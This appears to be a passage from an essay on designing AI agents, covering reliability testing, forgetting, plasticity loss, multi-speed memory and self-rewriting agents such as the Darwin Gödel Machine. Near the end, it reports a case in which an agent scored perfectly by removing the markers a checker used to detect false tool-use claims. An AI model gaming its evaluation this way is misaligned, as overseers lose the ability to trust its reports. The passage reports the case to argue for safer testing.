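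The two agents need very different levels of reliability. Suppose the robot hands over four doses of medicine a day and the family will accept one mistake in ten years, or one in 14,600 doses. To be 95% confident that the robot meets this standard, testers would need about 43,800 trials without a mistake, which is hardly practical. If the team adds a locked dispenser that independently catches 99% of mistakes, the robot itself can make one mistake in 146 doses, and testers need only about 440 trials without one. Changing the equipment around the robot makes the reliability it needs much easier to achieve and to test.

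The mathematics researcher can fail on almost every attempt and still solve the problem. If it succeeds in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 200 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. The real chance would be lower, because repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. This approach works only because a proof-checking program can discard the failures automatically. The program can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, so people should check both.

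### How the lists can mislead

We would misjudge both agents if we copied the human list. Suppose the mathematics researcher gets full marks for seven of the ten abilities used by Hendrycks and colleagues, and zero for vision, hearing and speed. Its total would be 70%, but it would score just over 20% on Fourati's measure, below GPT-5, even though it might be ideal for its job. The robot could score 100% and still be unable to hold a spoon, because the list leaves out movement.

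The human list is still useful as a reminder. A team that thinks only about meals and medicines might forget metacognition, and its robot might then carry out a misheard instruction instead of asking for it to be repeated. The team should consider every item on the list, but include only the capabilities that at least one task requires.

Even when the list of capabilities fits the job, an average score can hide a disqualifying weakness. Suppose one robot scores 95% on nine tests and 20% on memory, while another scores 82% on all ten. The first has the higher average, 87.5%. But if every test has a minimum of 80%, only the second is acceptable. The first fails on memory and will forget that the doctor has stopped a medicine. A team should first reject every candidate that misses a minimum, then compare the rest on cost or average performance.

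A profile of abilities also doesn't reveal an agent's architecture. The abilities in CHC, like g, are patterns in test scores and needn't correspond to separate parts of a mind, although Hendrycks and colleagues describe human cognition as "a complex architecture composed of many distinct abilities". GPT-5's zero for storing memories doesn't show which part it lacks, either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory system could be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. The home-care robot could meet its memory requirement with such a module, by keeping searchable notes outside the model, or by retraining the whole model every night while it charges.

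All three designs might pass the same test by remembering the change of medicine for a year, but they would probably fail in different ways. The robot might not look up a note when it needs to, and nightly retraining might overwrite something the robot learned in the spring. To choose between the designs, the team would have to test for these failures separately and measure how much of the 50 watts each design uses.

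## Deciding whether an agent's architecture should stay fixed

A home-care robot that remembers a change of medicine for a year must change in some way after it leaves the factory, but its architecture may not need to change. Machines are a better test of Sloman's view of self-modification than children are, because engineers can check exactly which parts of a machine have changed.

### What can change after deployment

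At least four things can change in an AI agent once it is in use:

| What changes | Example in the robot | Does the architecture change? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | It records that the doctor has stopped a medicine | No |
| Weights (the network's parameters) | Nightly training makes it better at recognising a new kettle | No |
| Harness | It adds a program that checks every dose against the notes | Yes, if the change adds or links large parts |
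| Network structure | It gains new units or layers | Only if they form a large new part or link |

In most current systems, the network stays the same. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as largely static after deployment. A model can learn from the text in its context, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless a harness saves notes. New weights and new structure usually come only when the developer trains another model.

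Sloman distinguished changes that an individual can go through from those that take generations of evolution or, in machines, major re-engineering. Most architectural changes to AI systems still come from re-engineering. Harnesses are the main exception, because some agents can now rewrite their own.

### How a network forgets

Developers have a good reason to freeze the weights. Further training can erase what a network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because different skills share the same weights. Take a tiny network whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero:

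1. In the first task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 10. Training raises the two weights equally until each is 5.
2. In the second task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 1. Only w₁ affects the output, so training lowers it from 5 to 1.
3. When the first task comes back, the network answers 1 + 5 = 6 instead of 10.

Weights of 1 and 9 would have solved both tasks, and training on both together would have found them. But training on the second task alone doesn't penalize errors on the first. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but it means storing them and paying to train on them again. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) note in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that the usual way to add a lot of new data has been to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on everything. For a large language model, that can cost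 millions of dollars.

### How a network loses the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This problem is separate from forgetting old tasks, and it matters even when forgetting them is acceptable.

Many networks are made of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose a unit's total is 2x − 5 and x is always between 0 and 2. The total is never higher than −1, so the unit always outputs zero. If the weight changes from 2 to 2.1, the highest total is −0.8 and the output is still zero. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change would affect the error, so it leaves this unit as it is. As more units become dormant this way, fewer are left to learn anything new.

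Dohare and colleagues showed how severely a network can lose its ability to learn. From ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, they made a long series of tasks that each required a network to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in scores meant the network was getting worse at learning. Networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

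In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five new ones at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same objects, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain this result, because the network kept training on the old objects too. Performance could also decline when the task stayed the same. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk on a surface with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse until it failed every attempt.

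Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few steps to ordinary training:

1. After each update, estimate how useful each unit is from the size of its output and of its outgoing weights.
2. Every so often, pick the least useful unit that has had enough time to develop.
3. Give it new random incoming weights, so that it can learn something different.
4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that it doesn't disturb the rest of the network at first.

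At the researchers' setting, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. The loss of plasticity disappeared in the 100-object experiment, and the network kept learning well in the long series of paired pictures. Penalising large weights, a much older technique, also helped in many cases. Neither method changes the architecture, since the network keeps the same parts and links. These results do not show that replacing units prevents forgetting, because in one experiment the network had to perform only its current task and in the other it kept practising the old ones.

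These experiments used fairly small image networks and a simulated robot. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, over and over. After each round, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. Models of every size eventually became slower to learn, but larger ones lasted longer. If P is the number of parameters, the decline began after about

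1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

blocks of training, each of 5 billion tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. A model ten times as large would last only 6.7 times as long, so size delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

The effect was much milder than in the image networks. The largest model had become more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it began to decline. Three small models that trained on all the languages mixed together also declined, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. Dormant units became more common in some models but not in others, and no single measurement explained the loss. Reviving dormant units alone may therefore not be enough for language models.

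### Memories that update at different speeds

A network that learns quickly from new information also tends to overwrite old information quickly. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that frequent updates help a model adapt but can fit it to passing details, while slower updates make it more stable but less responsive. A designer can give different parts of the network different update speeds.

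*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents a model called Hope, built on this principle. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token but keeps nothing once the text is gone, while the feed-forward layers keep what they learned in training but never change afterwards. Hope has a chain of feed-forward blocks that keep updating after training, each at its own rate. Over a text of 8,192 tokens, for instance, one block might update 16 times, another four times and another once. Hope also has a recurrent layer that adjusts its own learning rule as it reads, including how strongly each token changes its memory. *Nested Learning* calls this layer self-modifying, but its parts and the connections between them stay the same.

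Tests of the multi-speed memory used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not learned in training. A model using ordinary in-context learning could translate when it studied only one language, but when it studied both in sequence, its performance fell almost to its original level. After studying both in sequence, a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's single-language results.

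The researchers don't claim to have solved forgetting. They expect any network with limited capacity to lose some information to make room for more. Hope is also worse than a transformer at looking up exact details, scoring 41.9 against 67.3 on one test of extracting facts from documents.

*Proteus* (2026) extends the design by activating the memory in steps, which made Hope more reliable on long texts. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying layer to images but points out a difficulty with the multi-speed memory. A language model can keep learning by checking its next-token predictions, but an image classifier has no equally natural signal.

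The main successor from Google, *Language Models Need Sleep*, adds periods in which the model receives little or no new input. During this "sleep", it unlocks new parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. Then it "dreams", which means that it generates practice material for itself and learns to produce the kind that improves its performance. The researchers tested how well models could answer questions about passages they had studied earlier and could no longer see:

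| Model | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep with two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |

On this test, letting the model practise by dreaming added 10 to 13 points, while two extra levels of memory added only one or two points.

### Networks that grow

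For decades, researchers have built networks that add units during training. In 1990 Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere, who later helped write the Common Model, published a method that starts with no hidden units. Whenever the error stops falling, the program adds a unit and trains it to track the remaining error. Under the rule of scale, adding one unit is too small a change to count as a change of architecture, though a network can end up with many added units.

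In 2016 Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind built a network that adds a whole column of layers for each new task, freezes the old columns and links them to the new one. This is a better example of a changing architecture, and learning a new task can't make the network worse at an old one because the weights for the old task never change. But the network grows with every task, so ten tasks need ten columns and 45 sets of links between them. Someone also has to specify which task the network is doing.

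Sleep can also expand a model by unlocking new parameters. On three mathematics tests, a model that expanded this way scored 79.2, 69.0 and 46.1, compared with 78.2, 67.9 and 44.9 for a version that could not expand. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues found a similar gain of about one point per test when they added expansion to another training method. The gain is probably real, since it appeared in all six comparisons, but it is small, and each test has only about 30 questions. Adding parameters inside an existing block also increases capacity without creating a new division of work.

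### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 1996, Sloman called it an open question whether a program that could write only low-level code could extend itself by inventing better programming languages or a new operating system. Nobody has built quite such a program, but some agents now write their own tools.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple programming agent. It consisted of a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the new system relies on tests:

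1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the records of its own failures and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gained better editing tools, ways to manage long texts, and a step for reviewing their own work. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

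Improving an editing tool is a minor change, but adding a separate review step can count as a change of architecture. The language model and the procedure for choosing agents from the archive stayed the same throughout. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed another restriction by letting the agent rewrite the code that proposes improvements. The new system's gains on Polyglot were similar to the original's, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Some agents gave themselves a permanent memory and a way to track their performance. The procedures they developed for improving agents also worked when the task was changed to grading solutions to mathematics problems. The experiments used fixed tests and frozen models, and they haven't shown that such improvement speeds itself up.

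*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Live-SWE-Agent changes its harness, especially its tools, while working on a problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the more freely a system can modify itself, the harder it is to make sure it keeps improving and doesn't degenerate.

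An agent can benefit from a new harness even if that harness never changes again. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a search program to rewrite the code around Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the model's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles rose from 32.5% to 89.5%. The search took place before the final test, so the developers could have shipped the result as a fixed design.

### Testing an agent that keeps changing

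A fixed design is easier to test, because people use the same agent that the team tested. If the home-care robot rewrote its harness every week, repeating its 440 reliability trials for each version would take 52 × 440, or 22,880, trials a year. If the team didn't retest and each weekly change had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%.

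Selecting changes by their test scores can also make the tests less trustworthy. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims. A self-modifying agent should therefore have no access to the code that evaluates it, and its developers should keep some tests out of the selection process.

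Fixed designs are also easier to copy. A company with 1,000 identical robots can study a fault in one and repair them all, but if each robot changes in its own way, the company has 1,000 designs to maintain. However, one fault can affect all the identical robots on the same day, and the variety that Sloman valued would limit the damage.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its architecture is fixed. A false note that the doctor has doubled a dose could be as dangerous as a bad change to the code. But a nurse can read a note and delete it, while a mistake spread across millions of weights is much harder to find. This is a good reason to make as many changes as possible through notes.

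The case for changing the design depends on how quickly the niche shifts. Suppose a fixed robot loses d points of performance a month as its owner's home and health change, and each redesign and retest costs as much as losing C points for a month. If the company updates the robot every T months, it loses an average of dT/2 points from being out of date and C/T from the updates. The total is lowest when

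T = √(2C ÷ d).

With d = 1 and C = 18, the company should update the robot every six months. If the niche shifts four times as fast, the best interval is three months. If better automatic tests reduce C from 18 to 2 while d stays at 1, the best interval is two months. The choice is therefore mostly about how often to change an agent. An agent on a long space mission might have to change itself between updates, but a robot in a town can usually wait for the next one.

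### Whether learning from context is enough

Perhaps a fixed network can already change its behaviour enough. A computer can run new programs without any change to its circuits. Similarly, instructions and notes can greatly change what a language model does without changing its weights. They can also divide the work differently, such as by having one copy of the model write a plan and another criticise it. Sloman might well have called that a new architecture, because he thought a system could have several architectures at different levels, from its hardware to its software. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether "the agent" means the network or the whole system.

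Notes may still be a poor substitute for learning. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues compare today's language models to people with amnesia. If anything, the models are more limited, since Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, could still improve at tracing a star. A network with frozen weights can carry over only what it or its harness writes down, and a skill such as supporting a frail person's arm is hard to put into words.

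The experiment with Manchu and Kalamang is some evidence that learning from context is insufficient, but the ordinary model had no searchable notes. A harness that saved the material for each language and retrieved it when needed might have closed much of the gap. Hope also kept the same architecture throughout, so its success supports changing an agent's weights but isn't evidence for changing its architecture.

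A better test would give three agents the same long series of unfamiliar jobs, with equal limits on memory and computation. The first would have a fixed network and searchable notes, the second would also update its weights, and the third could also add parts or rewrite its harness. If the first agent performed as well as the others however long the series became, learning from context would be enough. If it did worse than the others but the second did as well as the third, agents would need to keep updating their weights but could keep a fixed architecture. Sloman's view would gain support if the third agent outperformed both.

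Even then, the researchers should give a frozen copy of its final design to a new agent and repeat the series. If the new agent did equally well throughout, the advantage would have come from finding a better design rather than from continuing to change it.
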